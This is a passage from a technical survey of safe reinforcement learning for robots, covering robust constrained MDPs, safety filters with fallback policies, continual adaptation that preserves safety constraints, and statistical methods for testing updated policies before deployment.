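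They also make a more basic criticism, that the guarantee applies to the training procedure and not to the individual policy in its actual environment. Under the theorem, a policy is safe if the penalty was large enough, but engineers get no measurement of whether their own policy is safe on their own robot. Fine-tuning makes this harder because the fine-tuned policy visits different states. Engineers would have to compute its penalized cost in simulation again, and the result would still depend on the same assumption.

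### Planning for the worst simulator

A *robust* CMDP replaces the average over simulators with the worst case. The policy has to

maximize min_{P∈𝒫} J_r(π; P)

subject to max_{P∈𝒫} J_c(π; P) ≤ d

where P is one model of how the robot moves and 𝒫 is the *uncertainty set*. *Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026) describes this set as all the transition probabilities that are plausible given the available data. In *Fuz-RL* (2026), it contains every model within a fixed distance of a nominal one. The policy with a cost of 2 on good floors and 14 on slippery ones would fail this constraint, because its worst case exceeds the budget of 10.

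If the real robot's dynamics belong to the set, its expected cost cannot exceed the budget, and this guarantee requires neither L nor λ. The guarantee does not cover conditions left out of the set, such as doormats, so engineers still have to choose a set that is large enough. If the set is very large, however, there may be no policy that is both safe and useful.

Finding the worst case takes a lot of computation. The worst model depends on the policy, so the algorithm has to search again whenever the policy changes. The worst model for reward can also differ from the worst one for cost. For instance, a heavy payload might slow the robot most, while a slippery floor might cause the most falls. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) notes that algorithms can compute worst-case values efficiently for several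 well-known kinds of uncertainty set, but its analysis covers a finite number of states and actions. With neural-network policies, researchers usually approximate the worst case by training across several simulators or by training an adversary that interferes with the robot's actions.

Many robust methods also assume a *rectangular* uncertainty set. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that in such a set, the uncertainty for one state and action is independent of the uncertainty for all the others. The assumption simplifies the calculation but can make the policy too cautious. Suppose a rough floor catches the robot's toe as it lifts a foot, and a smooth floor makes the foot slip as it pushes off, each at a cost of 6. The total on either floor is 6, which is within a budget of 10. A rectangular set lets the floor be rough at one moment and smooth the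 next, so the worst-case total is 12 and the policy fails the constraint. The policy then has to become more cautious, even though it already meets the constraint on both floors.

RAMU is a compromise between the average and the worst case. It takes a recorded transition and creates several variants of the next state, as if the physics had been slightly different:

s̃′ = s + (s′ − s)(1 + x)

In the experiments by Queeney and Benosman, x is a random number between −0.2 and 0.2, drawn separately for each component of the state. If a joint moved by 10 degrees in the recording, it moves by 8 to 12 degrees in the variants. The cost critic evaluates five variants, and the program averages the results, giving worse ones more weight. The weights in the experiments, from worst result to best, are approximately 0.46, 0.23, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.06. If the five cost estimates are 12, 10, 9, 8 and 6, the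 ordinary average is 9, but the weighted average is about 10.3. The critic therefore learns to predict a higher cost wherever small changes in the physics could be harmful.

Queeney and Benosman prove that this weighting is equivalent to planning for the worst distribution in a certain set of reweighted versions of the distribution that produces the variants. The algorithm gets this protection without searching for the worst case, and it needs only one training environment.

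RAMU was compared with other methods on five simulated tasks, using five training seeds and test environments whose physics differed from training. Reward and cost in the table are relative to standard safe reinforcement learning, which ignores uncertainty about the physics.

| Method | Tests within budget | Relative reward | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard safe reinforcement learning | 51% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
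| Domain randomization of the parameter that later changed | 76% | 1.14 | 0.72 |
| Domain randomization of a different parameter | 55% | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| RAMU | 80% | 1.08 | 0.51 |
| Training against an adversary | 82% | 1.05 | 0.48 |

Across five tasks, randomizing the wrong parameter hardly improved safety. As in the doormat example, variety in training helped only when it included the kind of change the policy later encountered. RAMU did better without any information about which parameter would change, and it earned slightly more reward than training against an adversary. When RAMU used an ordinary average of the variants instead of a weighted one, 74% of tests stayed within budget, so most of the improvement came from considering variants rather than from how they were weighted.

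Even so, RAMU exceeded the budget in a fifth of the tests. Its guarantee covers only the variants the engineers chose, and a real change in physics may not resemble any of them. Increasing or decreasing a joint's movement by up to 20% imitates a weak motor reasonably well, but it does not reproduce a foot suddenly losing its grip.

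## Staying safe while the policy is still learning on hardware

Fine-tuning keeps changing a policy, so one that was safe on its first run may become unsafe. The usual protection combines a safety filter with a fallback policy. The learning policy acts only while the robot is out of danger. Otherwise, the fallback takes over until it has stabilized the robot.

The fallback has to take over early enough to prevent a fall, but not so early that the learner gets little practice. If it then hands back control too soon, the two policies alternate rapidly and can drive the robot into states that neither was trained on.

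### From simulated robots to Google's A1

*Protective Policy Transfer* (Yu, Liu and Turk, 2020) trained every part of this design in simulation. The fallback was rewarded for keeping the robot upright. The filter was a network that estimated how safe the robot would be if it followed the task policy for one more step and the fallback after that. A single threshold on this estimate made the robot switch back and forth between the two policies, so the method used a lower threshold for starting the fallback and a higher one for ending it. In a new environment, the robot began with the fallback alone. The method then lowered each threshold in turn until the robot failed, which limited adaptation to two failures.

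They tested the method on four simulated robots. One was an A1 that had to climb low steps with a limit on motor power, and its training had included neither the steps nor the limit. It scored 1,282 with this method and 475 with domain randomization alone. A less constrained search for the thresholds reached 1,616, but the robot failed about ten times during the search.

Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, used a critic that estimates risk:

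Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) · γ_risk · E[ Q_risk(s′, a′) ]

Here c is 1 if the state violates the constraint and 0 otherwise. The fallback acts whenever the risk of the learner's proposed action exceeds a threshold. With γ_risk = 0.9, a violation that is sure to happen in 3 steps gives a risk of 0.73, while one 20 steps away gives 0.12, so the discount factor helps determine how early the fallback takes over.

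Recovery RL trains its critic and fallback on recorded violations before the learner starts. For a da Vinci surgical robot, which had to reach a point without touching obstacles, these recordings came from steering the arm towards the nearest obstacle. In three training runs per method, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning for Legged Locomotion* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), from Google, applied the design to a walking robot, the A1. The fallback took over when the body's height left the range of 20 to 30 cm, when its roll or pitch exceeded about 15 degrees, or when it moved sideways or rolled too fast. The researchers set the filter's limits by hand, adjusting them on the real robot with a random policy in control to find ones that prevented falls. The learner lost 1 point of reward for every step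 that the fallback controlled.

| Task on the real A1 | Practice | Falls | Steps under the fallback | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walking with little energy | 45 min | 0 | From 20% to almost none | 34% less energy than the standard trot |
| Walking with the feet close together | 29 min | 0 | 6.8% in the first round of training | Feet 9 cm apart, 41% closer than normal |
| Balancing on two legs | 28 min | 4 | From 82.5% to 67.5% | Up to four hops in a row |

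*Learning Locomotion Skills Safely in the Real World* (Yang, 2022) reports the number of falls in the last row. Only the balancing policy was pre-trained in simulation. After that policy had trained on hardware, the fallback still controlled the robot for two thirds of the steps, so the low number of falls is weak evidence of how well the learner balances on its own.

Before the learner resumes control, a simplified model of the robot's motion is used to predict where the learner would take it, and the fallback keeps control if that path leads back to the limits. In simulation, predicting 20 steps (0.32 seconds) ahead cut falls from 551 to 204, but use of the fallback almost doubled. The real robot could not compute these predictions fast enough, so the fallback kept control for one second each time. The hardware results therefore support the hand-set limits and the fallback but don't test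 the prediction.

### A cost budget that decides which policy acts

SOOPER, the method that Wendl and colleagues published in 2026, connects the filter to the budget of a CMDP. The robot may incur some cost, but the filter hands over before the expected total exceeds the budget. SOOPER has three main parts:

- **A cautious prior policy** serves as the fallback. Engineers can train it in simulation, for instance with SPiDR, or on recordings from the robot. It stays fixed while the learner changes.
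- **A learned model** predicts the robot's next state. It consists of several neural networks, and the spread σ of their predictions measures how uncertain the model is. The networks train on all the real data collected so far, so σ should shrink where the robot has practised.
- **A pessimistic cost critic** estimates the cost that would follow if the robot took the learner's proposed action now and followed the prior policy from then on.

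The critic computes this estimate inside the learned model, where it adds a charge for uncertainty at every step:

Q(s, a) = E[ Σₖ γᵏ ( c(sₖ, aₖ) + λ · ‖σ(sₖ, aₖ)‖ ) ]

The weight λ determines how pessimistic the estimate is. At each step t of a real episode, the learner acts only if

C_t + γᵗ · Q(s_t, a_t) < d

where C_t is the discounted cost so far and d is the budget. Otherwise, the prior policy acts.

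With a budget of 10 and a cost so far of 6, a predicted cost of 3, already discounted to the start of the episode, brings the total to 9, so the learner acts. If the predicted cost is 5, the total of 11 is over budget and the prior policy takes over.

Real data can change this decision even if the robot's expected behaviour stays the same. Suppose the predicted 5 consists of 2 for expected violations and 3 for uncertainty. After more practice nearby, the networks agree more closely and the uncertainty term falls to 1. This lowers the prediction to 3, so the learner may take an action that the filter previously blocked.

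The rule works because the prediction covers only one action by the learner. If the total is under budget, the robot can take that action and still stay within budget by returning to cautious behaviour afterwards. At the next step, the robot repeats the check using the new state and the cost it has actually incurred.

Discounting weakens the rule as an episode goes on. With γ = 0.99, a cost of 1 at every step from the start of an episode adds up to 100, but if those costs begin after 500 steps, γᵗ reduces the total to 0.66. A learner that has used little of its budget by then could crash and still stay within it. This weakness comes from the discounted CMDP, and engineers can limit it with short episodes or a discount factor closer to 1.

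### Teaching the learner to avoid a handover

A filter that only blocks actions does not teach the learner to behave better. The effect of a handover on the learner depends on how the program records it. Recovery RL records the action the learner proposed with the state the fallback produced. Without this relabelling, the learner rarely completed its task, because it could not connect its proposals with their results. With relabelling alone, however, the learner sees a dangerous action followed by a rescue. Google's penalty of 1 point per step makes the rescue unattractive, but someone has to choose its size.

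SOOPER derives the penalty from the prior policy's performance. The learner trains in the learned model, where it can try dangerous actions without harm. A run in the model ends where the filter would hand control to the prior policy on the real robot. The learner then receives a final reward, which is a pessimistic estimate of the reward the prior policy would collect from that state onwards.

Suppose a race car can cut close to an obstacle, earn a reward of 10 and trigger a handover, after which the prior policy would earn another 20. Ignoring discounting, the total is 30, so training favours a slightly wider line that earns 45 without a handover. If the prior policy would earn 40 after the handover, the closer line totals 50 and training favours it. The learner therefore avoids handovers only where it can do better by keeping control, and the filter still applies to every real handover.

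Wendl and colleagues tested this by removing the early endings on two simulated tasks, a cart that swings up a pole and a race car. The learner's costs stayed high without early endings, but with them, costs fell and the prior policy took over less often as training went on.

The learner also earns a bonus for visiting states where the networks disagree. The same disagreement raises the filter's cost estimate, so the learner explores uncertain behaviour only as far as the budget allows. The data it collects there reduces the uncertainty, so it can explore further in the next episode.

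### What the theorem guarantees

The theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the robot's expected discounted cost stays within budget in every training episode. It needs these conditions:

- The prior policy meets the budget under every model that the initial knowledge allows. From every state, its expected future cost on the real robot is also no higher than that of the best policy that meets the constraint.
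- The model is *calibrated*, which means that the real robot's average next state always lies within a known multiple β of σ from the model's prediction.
- The robot's motion, reward and cost change smoothly with state and action, at rates that the engineers know. The motion is also regular enough to learn from limited data.
- Random disturbances are independent and follow the same Gaussian distribution at every step.

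1 − δ is the probability that the model is calibrated, not the share of the robot's runs that will be free of accidents. Because the limit applies to expected cost, individual runs can exceed the budget.

Some of these conditions are hard to meet on a robot. As with the SPiDR bound, the real rate of change can be very large, for instance when a foot catches the edge of a step. A group of neural networks also isn't guaranteed to be calibrated, and like SPiDR's simulators, the networks can all make similar wrong predictions. Wendl and colleagues report that the uncertainty estimates were reliable in practice. SOOPER also stayed within budget in simulated tests where random errors added to the commands violated the Gaussian condition.

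The weight λ in the proof is also very large:

λ = C̄ · γ/(1 − γ) · (1 + √n) · β/σ_noise

Here n is the number of components in the state, σ_noise is the size of the random disturbances, and C̄ is a constant at least as large as the highest cost of one step. With γ = 0.99, four components and C̄ = 1, λ is 297 times β/σ_noise. A weight that large could block the learner almost everywhere. Wendl and colleagues tried several weights on the cart-and-pole task. As expected, larger weights made the robot meet the constraint more reliably but earned less reward.

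Under the same conditions, a second theorem bounds the reward lost during training compared with the best safe policy. The total loss grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average loss per episode shrinks. Earlier methods with comparable guarantees often explored first and learned the task afterwards, so the robot could perform arbitrarily badly during exploration.

### SOOPER on a real race car

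In the hardware test, a remote-controlled race car had a task like the one in the SPiDR tests, with three tyres as obstacles. Delays in commands and motion-capture measurements made the task harder. The prior policy came from a physics-based simulator of the car, and SOOPER then trained on real driving. Over five training runs, the car ended with about twice the prior policy's reward, and its measured cost stayed within budget throughout training.

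The reported costs are averages over the five runs with their standard errors, so a single run could have exceeded the limit even if the average did not. The result also comes from a car, which can stop without falling over. It is good evidence that the method can cope with real delays and tyre forces, but weaker evidence for walking robots, since the humanoid in the study was simulated.

In a second hardware test, the prior policy was trained on 25,000 transitions, about ten minutes of data, recorded while the policy from simulation drove the robot. Training penalized actions whose results were uncertain from the recordings. SOOPER again improved on the prior policy and stayed within budget. A prior policy trained this way does not have to rely on simulated physics, but something still has to drive the robot during recording.

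Wendl and colleagues also compared SOOPER with other methods on five simulated tasks whose physics changed after pre-training. SOOPER met the constraint throughout training on all five, and its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that met it.

### When the fallback has the simulator's errors too

All of these designs depend on a fallback that works when the robot needs it. But the fallback is often developed in the same simulator as the learner, and the filter may be too. If the simulated floor had more grip than the real one, the learner leans too far into a turn, the filter classifies the lean as safe, and the robot's foot slips when the fallback puts it down.

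Testing the fallback under average conditions can overstate how often it will save the robot during learning. Suppose it succeeds 99% of the time on good ground and 60% on slippery ground, and a tenth of the ground is slippery. Tests spread evenly over the area would show a success rate of about 95%. But the learner gets into trouble mostly where the simulator was wrong, which in this example is the slippery ground. If 80% of the handovers to the fallback happen there, it saves the robot in only 68% of all handovers.

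Hardware tests provide some evidence for this objection. On the A1, Yang and colleagues compared a neural network fallback trained in simulation with a conventional controller tuned in simulation, which plans the leg forces using a simple model of the body. The conventional controller worked better, possibly because it had fewer parameters to fit to the simulator. They also compared Recovery RL, using a risk critic from simulation, with a method that used hand-set limits. In the first round of training with the feet close together, both methods avoided falls, but the fallback controlled 75.6% of the steps under Recovery RL, compared with 6.8% under the hand-set limits. The researchers had trained the critic on a policy that deliberately sought violations, so it overestimated the danger. They point out that the same mismatch can also make a critic too permissive.

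A good filter is not enough either, because the fallback can fail after the filter detects danger. Thananjeyan and colleagues found that, in most of their tasks, the fallback was already in control when a violation occurred.

The fallback has an easier task because staying upright depends less on exact friction and motor strength than walking fast does. Yu and colleagues measured this difference by moving policies between two simulators.

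| Simulated robot | Share of the full run completed, task policy | Share completed, fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Hopper (one leg) | 15% | 75% |
| HalfCheetah (two legs, moving in a plane) | 30% | 100% |
| Walker2D (two legs, moving in a plane) | 17% | 97% |

These results strongly support the general idea, but only in simulation. The averages do not show separately how well the fallback performs when it takes over a robot that is about to fall, which is harder than keeping one upright from the start. The advantage also depends on the machine, because a hand-written fallback for a car can simply brake, while a legged robot has to regain its balance before it can stand still.

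**The fallback can train on a wider range of situations than the learner.** Yu and colleagues added random noise to the task policy's actions and started the fallback's training from the states it reached. Yang and colleagues pushed the simulated robot at random while it learned to recover. Such training prepares the fallback for many difficult situations, but only for the physical effects that the simulator includes. It can also become outdated as the learner changes. For example, a policy that has learned to walk faster may hand over control at speeds that the fallback never practised.

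In the Google study, the simulated robot fell in 9.5% of training runs while learning to pace, compared with 2.5% while learning to walk with its feet close together. The researchers attribute the falls during pacing to the sudden switch to the fallback's different gait, which made the robot wobble.

**A safety filter with hand-set limits on tilt and height doesn't need a critic trained in simulation, because the robot can measure both itself.** SLowRL uses tilt limits because safe regions from simulation had often proved ineffective on the real robot. But a limit is useful only if the fallback can still save the robot when it reaches that limit, which depends on the floor, the motors and the fallback itself. Google's researchers adjusted the limits on the real robot, which accounts for these factors under the test conditions.

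Stricter limits leave more room for error but give the learning policy less practice. When Yang and colleagues halved the allowed sideways and rolling speeds in simulation, falls decreased from 335 to 275, but use of the fallback more than doubled and the reward dropped from 1,575 to 677.

**Real data can correct the filter.** Recovery RL updates both its critic and its fallback during training, and SOOPER retrains its model after every episode. But these updates come too late for the first handover to the fallback. In a simulated test where an arm had to lift a block without toppling others, Thananjeyan and colleagues found that Recovery RL performed much worse without pre-training on recorded violations, while leaving out the later updates reduced performance far less. As few as 1,000 recorded transitions were enough for good performance.

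In SOOPER, real data improves the estimate of the prior policy's cost but doesn't change the policy. Even if the data shows that the prior policy is unsafe, the rule still switches to it because there is no other fallback. An operator can then stop the experiment, but has little time to do so if the robot is already falling.

The easier task and broader training make a fallback trained in simulation more likely to work, but they don't show that it does. Limits tested on the robot and a fallback trained on real recordings reduce the dependence on simulation. For a legged robot, the remaining test is to let the fallback catch the physical robot, preferably while a rope or a person can prevent a hard fall.

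### How training for reward erases caution

Fine-tuning can erase safe behavior that the learner acquired in simulation, even when a reliable fallback is available. The fallback's weights are usually separate, so updates to the learner don't change them. But if the learner was trained in simulation to slow down near a joint limit and fine-tuning rewards only speed, each update can make it slow down less. A filter may prevent the resulting accidents, but the learner becomes more dependent on it.

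*Self-Evolving AI for Humanoids* (Nguyen, Raha and colleagues, 2026) surveys methods for robots that keep learning after deployment and concludes that existing systems do not explicitly prevent an update from removing safety-critical abilities.

*Safe Continual Domain Adaptation after Sim2Real Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Josifovski, Gu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates the loss of caution on a KUKA arm. The arm used two joints to reach towards a target and hold its position. Each attempt lasted 10 seconds unless a joint reached a preset rotation limit first. Pre-training covered four targets and a wide range of joint stiffness, damping and sensor noise. The researchers then trained the policy on one target at a time, for 100 attempts each, and repeated the experiment with five random seeds.

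When optimized only for reward, the policy at first came slightly closer to the target. It then learned to move faster, overshot, ran into the joint limits, and did not recover.

The design of the reward probably contributed to this failure. At every step, the arm loses reward equal to its distance from the target. When it reaches a joint limit, the attempt ends and these losses stop. An arm that holds still 0.05 m from the target with 60 steps left loses another 3 points, while an arm that hits the limit at the same distance loses nothing more. The separate safety cost removes this advantage by penalizing the violation by the distance times the number of steps left, which is also 3 points. Training on the reward alone could therefore favor hitting the limit over holding still. With other rewards, training may erase caution more slowly.

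### Keeping the constraint active during adaptation

Safe Continual Domain Adaptation (SCDA), the method that Josifovski and colleagues propose, continues to optimize the safety cost on the robot. Each update depends on the current cost:

1. If the cost is well above its limit, the update only reduces the cost.
2. If the cost is well below its limit, the update only increases the reward.
3. If the cost is near its limit, the update combines both aims. Where they conflict, the algorithm removes from each proposed change the part that works against the other.

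Suppose a policy has two weights. The change that would increase reward fastest is (1, −1), and the change that would reduce cost fastest is (0, 1). These changes push the second weight in opposite directions. Removing from each change the part that opposes the other gives (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), whose average is (0.75, 0.25). A small step in that direction improves both reward and safety.

SCDA also discourages changes to weights that mattered in simulation, a technique known as elastic weight consolidation. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

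penalty = (λ/2) · Σᵢ Fᵢ · (θᵢ − θᵢ,sim)²

Here θᵢ is a weight of the policy and θᵢ,sim is its value after pre-training. The importance Fᵢ measures how strongly the weight affects the probabilities of the policy's actions in simulated runs. The λ in this formula sets the penalty's strength and is unrelated to the λ in SOOPER. With λ = 1, changing a weight by 0.1 adds 0.05 to the penalty if its importance is 10, but only 0.0005 if its importance is 0.1. The robot can therefore adapt mainly through weights that had little influence in simulation.

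The researchers tested the constraint and the penalty separately and together, both on the real arm and in a simulator matched to it.

| What training on the robot optimized | Important weights held back? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (zero-shot transfer) | Not applicable | Reached joint limits on some targets |
| Reward | No | Overshot and reached the joint limits |
| Reward | Yes | Also overshot and reached the joint limits |
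| Reward and safety cost | No | Adapted quickly, but did worse on the other targets |
| Reward and safety cost (SCDA) | Yes | Adapted more slowly, but kept most of its skill on the other targets |

Penalizing changes to important weights did not preserve safety on its own. The penalty protects weights that influence actions, whether or not those actions keep the robot safe, and even a small change can make the arm overshoot. Adding the safety cost preserved safety, partly by making the arm approach its target more slowly or stop short of it when the target was close to a joint limit. SCDA was the only method that beat zero-shot transfer on combined reward and cost over all four targets.

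The penalty slows adaptation, so if the policy from simulation is already unsafe on the robot, the unsafe behaviour lasts longer. A lower λ would let the policy correct itself sooner but forget more.

In a harder test, the arm had to guide a gripper to a 5 cm box without hitting the stand or exceeding its joint limits. After another 100 attempts of up to 20 seconds on the real robot, the success rate rose from 20% to 60%, and the average safety cost fell to zero. All the reported success rates are multiples of 20%, which would be consistent with one attempt by each of the five trained policies. If so, the number of successes rose from one to three, which could easily be chance.

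SCDA assumes that the real arm stays within the range of physics covered in simulation. It cannot detect when this stops being true, and it has no fallback. The policy learns from a violation after it happens, which is acceptable when a violation means that a slow arm stops short of its mechanical limit, but a walking robot would need a filter as well.

Wendl and colleagues tried such a combination in simulation. They kept SOOPER's filter but trained the learner with CRPO, an algorithm that optimizes reward and cost directly, instead of ending imagined runs at the handover. The robot stayed safe during training, but it learned more slowly and earned less reward than with SOOPER.

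## Testing an updated policy before it controls the robot

Each round of fine-tuning produces a new policy, and tests of the old one do not show whether the new one is safe. A filter and a fallback can catch some of the new policy's mistakes, but engineers also need to know how often it will fail. They can estimate this by running it several times and counting the failures.

### What a few clean trials show

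If a policy fails with probability p in each trial and the trials are independent, the chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Trials, all without failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 59 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% |

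Ten trials without a failure are weak evidence that a policy is reliable, because a policy that fails once in 20 trials on average has a 60% chance of passing all ten. A single failure also means more testing, since it then takes 473 trials in total to bring the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate below 1%.

The hypothetical two-hour session from the discussion of hardware limits allowed 120 attempts of 20 seconds each. At that rate, 299 trials would take two and a half sessions, with no time left for training. Even a 1% failure rate per trial would mean a fall about every 33 minutes of walking.

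The count of trials starts again from zero after each policy update, because even a small change in the robot's commands can make a foot slip. If training updates the policy after every episode, a robot that practises for 20 episodes runs about 20 different policies, once each.

Testing many versions also increases the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. A policy with a true failure rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of completing 299 trials without a failure. If engineers test 20 such policies, the chance that at least one passes is about 64%.

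The bound also applies only to the conditions of the trials. If the robot walked on a dry floor with cool motors, the bound may not hold on a wet floor or with hot motors.

### Choosing among policies prepared in simulation

A team can manage with fewer trials if each one also provides information about policies that the robot has not tried. Kaushik, Arndt and Kyrki (2022), in *SafeAPT*, used this idea with a Kuka arm that hits an ice-hockey puck with a floorball stick. The puck has to stop at a target without sliding too close to the edge of the table, and the arm does not know the friction in advance. The method has four steps:

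1. In simulation, a search algorithm builds a collection of policies that send the puck to different places. It repeatedly picks a stored policy, changes it slightly at random, and runs it with several friction values.
2. Each policy receives a safety score, which is the puck's smallest distance from the edge at any of those friction values. If two policies send the puck to the same small area, the program keeps the one with the higher score.
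3. On the real arm, two statistical models called Gaussian processes predict the reward and safety score of every stored policy, along with the uncertainty of each prediction. The predictions start at the simulated values. Each real shot then corrects them, most strongly for policies that aim at nearby places.
4. The program rules out every policy that might be unsafe and runs the one with the highest expected improvement in reward. It then updates both models and chooses again.

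This procedure is a form of safe Bayesian optimization. A policy stays in the running only if

μ − κσ ≥ the safety limit

Here μ is the predicted safety score, σ is its standard deviation, and κ determines how cautious the choice is. With a limit of 10 cm and κ = 2, a policy with a predicted distance of 18 cm and a standard deviation of 3 cm passes, since 18 − 6 = 12. A policy with a predicted distance of 20 cm and a standard deviation of 6 cm fails, since 20 − 12 = 8. If a real shot nearby reduces that standard deviation to 4 cm, the second policy passes too, since 20 − 8 = 12.

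If the Gaussian process is accurate, the chance that a chosen policy violates the limit is at most 2.3% for κ = 2 and 0.13% for κ = 3. Over 15 shots with κ = 2, the chance of at least one violation could be as high as 34%. Kaushik and colleagues tuned the models' settings in simulation, so the models' accuracy on the real arm is an assumption.

On the real arm, they ran each method eight times, with 15 shots per run. The target was 10 cm from the safety boundary.

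| Method | Average violations per run | Best reward before any violation (maximum 1) |
|---|---|---|
| SafeAPT | 0 | 0.97 |
| SafeAPT, trusting the simulated safety scores | 4.4 | 0.89 |
| SafeAPT, with one friction value in simulation | 3.0 | 0.79 |
| Bayesian optimization without prepared policies | 0.72 | 0.43 |

The policies in the second row had safety scores based on the worst of several simulated friction values, yet on hardware the puck crossed the boundary in more than a quarter of the shots. Updating the safety predictions after each real shot removed the violations. In simulated tests with an arm that had to avoid four unsafe regions, SafeAPT still averaged 0.33 violations per 20 attempts.

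In SafeAPT's tests, the real arm took 120 shots over eight runs without a safety violation. The shots were not independent, because each choice of policy depended on the earlier shots in the same run, so it is safer to count runs. Eight runs without a violation give an upper bound of about 31% on the chance that a run contains one, whereas 120 independent shots would have given a bound of about 2.5% per shot. The 31% bound applies to the procedure for selecting policies, not to any single policy, so the count does not restart when the arm tries another policy from the collection.

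The method is less useful when fine-tuning changes all of a network's weights. According to Kaushik and colleagues, Bayesian optimization on physical robots is practical for only about ten parameters. SafeAPT avoids this limit by searching over the two coordinates of the puck's final position instead of the 119 numbers that describe the arm's movement, so it can only choose among policies that simulation has already produced.

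### Adding a realistic stage before deployment

As Tangri and Calliess describe it, *Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) instead places a highly realistic intermediate environment between the training simulator and the real world, and adds a learned shield, which is a kind of safety filter. A policy can then make some of its mistakes before deployment.

Results from the intermediate stage can also support a bound on performance in new surroundings. The bound comes from PAC-Bayes theory, which deals with a probability distribution over policies instead of a single policy. Engineers fix a starting distribution P₀ in advance, and training in N sampled environments changes it to P. In a standard form of the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ,

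failure rate in new environments ≤ failure rate in the N environments + √( [ KL(P‖P₀) + ln(2√N/δ) ] / (2N) )

The KL divergence measures how far training has moved the distribution. It corrects for fitting the policies to the sampled environments, so the same environments can be used for both training and testing. With a divergence of 5 and δ = 0.01, the square root is 0.25 for 100 environments and 0.08 for 1,000. If the policies failed in 5% of 1,000 environments, their failure rate in new ones would be at most about 13%.

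The new environments must come from the same distribution as the N sampled ones. The theorem can therefore cover a room with an unfamiliar arrangement of furniture, but not physics that the intermediate stage leaves out, such as how a loose doormat moves.

### Judging a new policy from an old policy's recordings

Tangri and Calliess run a new policy on the robot only after it passes a test. Their method, Dejavu, needs a baseline policy that already runs safely in the real environment and a candidate policy trained in simulation to replace it. The test uses recordings of the baseline to estimate how the candidate would have performed.

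It does this by giving each recorded action a weight:

ρ(s, a) = π_new(a | s) / π_old(a | s)

The top of the fraction is the candidate's probability of choosing action a in state s, and the bottom is the baseline's. For example, a robot might choose between a long step and a short one, with the baseline taking a long step 20% of the time and the candidate 30%. Long steps in the recordings get a weight of 0.3/0.2 = 1.5, and short steps get 0.7/0.8 = 0.875. If half of the long steps lead to a stumble, which has a cost of 1, and short steps never do, the baseline's average cost is 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10. The weighted average is 0.2 × 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.15, which equals the candidate's expected cost.

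In a longer run, earlier actions affect which states the robot reaches later. The program therefore multiplies the weights of all actions up to the step at which a cost occurs:

weighted cost of a run = Σₜ γᵗ · (ρ₀ × ρ₁ × … × ρₜ) · cₜ

The average of this value over enough runs of the baseline equals the candidate's expected cost in the real environment. The calculation does not use the simulator, so an inaccurate simulator can produce a bad candidate but cannot make it more likely to pass.

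### Why the two policies must stay close

The product of the ratios can become very large or very small. If the ratio is 1.1 at each of 100 steps, the product is about 13,800, so one recorded run can outweigh thousands of others. If the ratio is 0.9 at every step, the product is about 0.00003 and the run hardly counts.

Ratios above and below 1 usually cancel in part because their average under the baseline is 1 in every state, but their product can still vary widely. Tangri and Calliess calculate that if the policies differ by a KL divergence of 0.001 at each step, the logarithm of the ratio has a standard deviation of about 0.045 per step. Over 1,000 steps, the standard deviation of the product's logarithm grows to about 1.4, so products four times larger or smaller than usual are common.

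A divergence of 0.001 allows only a small change in the policy. For example, if two policies for a 12-joint robot add the same amount of Gaussian noise to every command and differ equally at every joint, their average commands can differ by only about 1.3% of the noise's standard deviation. With a standard deviation of 0.1 rad, or about 6 degrees, that is less than a tenth of a degree per joint.

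To control the weights, Dejavu penalizes the candidate during training in simulation for departing from the baseline. It also caps the accumulated product, at about 2.7 in the experiments. If the ratio is 1.1 at every step, the product reaches this cap after 11 steps.

Capping makes the estimated cost too low whenever the product of the ratios exceeds the cap, which can make a dangerous candidate look safe. Capping every ratio separately would be worse. With a cap of 1 on each ratio, the estimate could never exceed the baseline's cost, so a more dangerous candidate would look no worse than the policy it replaces.

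### When the test can stop

An ordinary 95% bound assumes that engineers decide in advance how many runs to collect. If they check the result after every batch and stop as soon as it looks good, they give an unsafe policy many chances to pass. Dejavu uses a bound that remains valid however often they check.

The calculation resembles a series of bets against the claim that the candidate's cost is at the limit. The capital starts at 1 and changes after each run:

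new capital = old capital × [ 1 + λ(m − Y) ]

Y is the weighted cost of the run and m is the limit, both rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The size of the bet, λ, must be set before the run. A run whose cost is below the limit increases the capital. If the candidate's expected cost were at or above the limit, the chance of the capital ever reaching 1/α would be at most α. With α = 0.025, a capital of 40 is therefore strong evidence that the expected cost is below the limit.

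By repeating this calculation for different values of m, the program obtains an upper bound U_n on the expected weighted cost after n runs. The candidate passes as soon as

U_n + γᴴ · c_max/(1 − γ) ≤ d

where d is the cost budget, H is the length of the recordings and c_max is the highest possible cost of one step. The second term covers everything that could go wrong after the recording ends. With γ = 0.99 and c_max = 1, it is only 0.004 for recordings of 1,000 steps but 37 for recordings of 100 steps.

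The program rejects a candidate policy that has not passed the test after a set amount of data, or earlier if the policy is unlikely to pass. Rejecting a safe candidate wastes an update but does not endanger the robot.

### One error budget for the robot's whole life

If every test had a 5% chance of approving an unsafe policy, these chances would add up to 100% after 20 tests, and the combined guarantee would be worthless. Dejavu instead fixes a lifetime budget α and divides it among the tests. In the basic schedule, test number j receives

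α_j = α / [ j(j + 1) ]

The shares are α/2, α/6, α/12 and so on, and they never add up to more than α. The table shows them for α = 0.05. The last column shows the levels Dejavu uses if every candidate passes.

| Test | Basic schedule | Capital needed under the basic schedule | Dejavu, if every candidate passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0250 | 40 | 0.0125 |
| 2 | 0.0083 | 120 | 0.0181 |
| 3 | 0.0042 | 240 | 0.0212 |
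| 4 | 0.0025 | 400 | 0.0232 |

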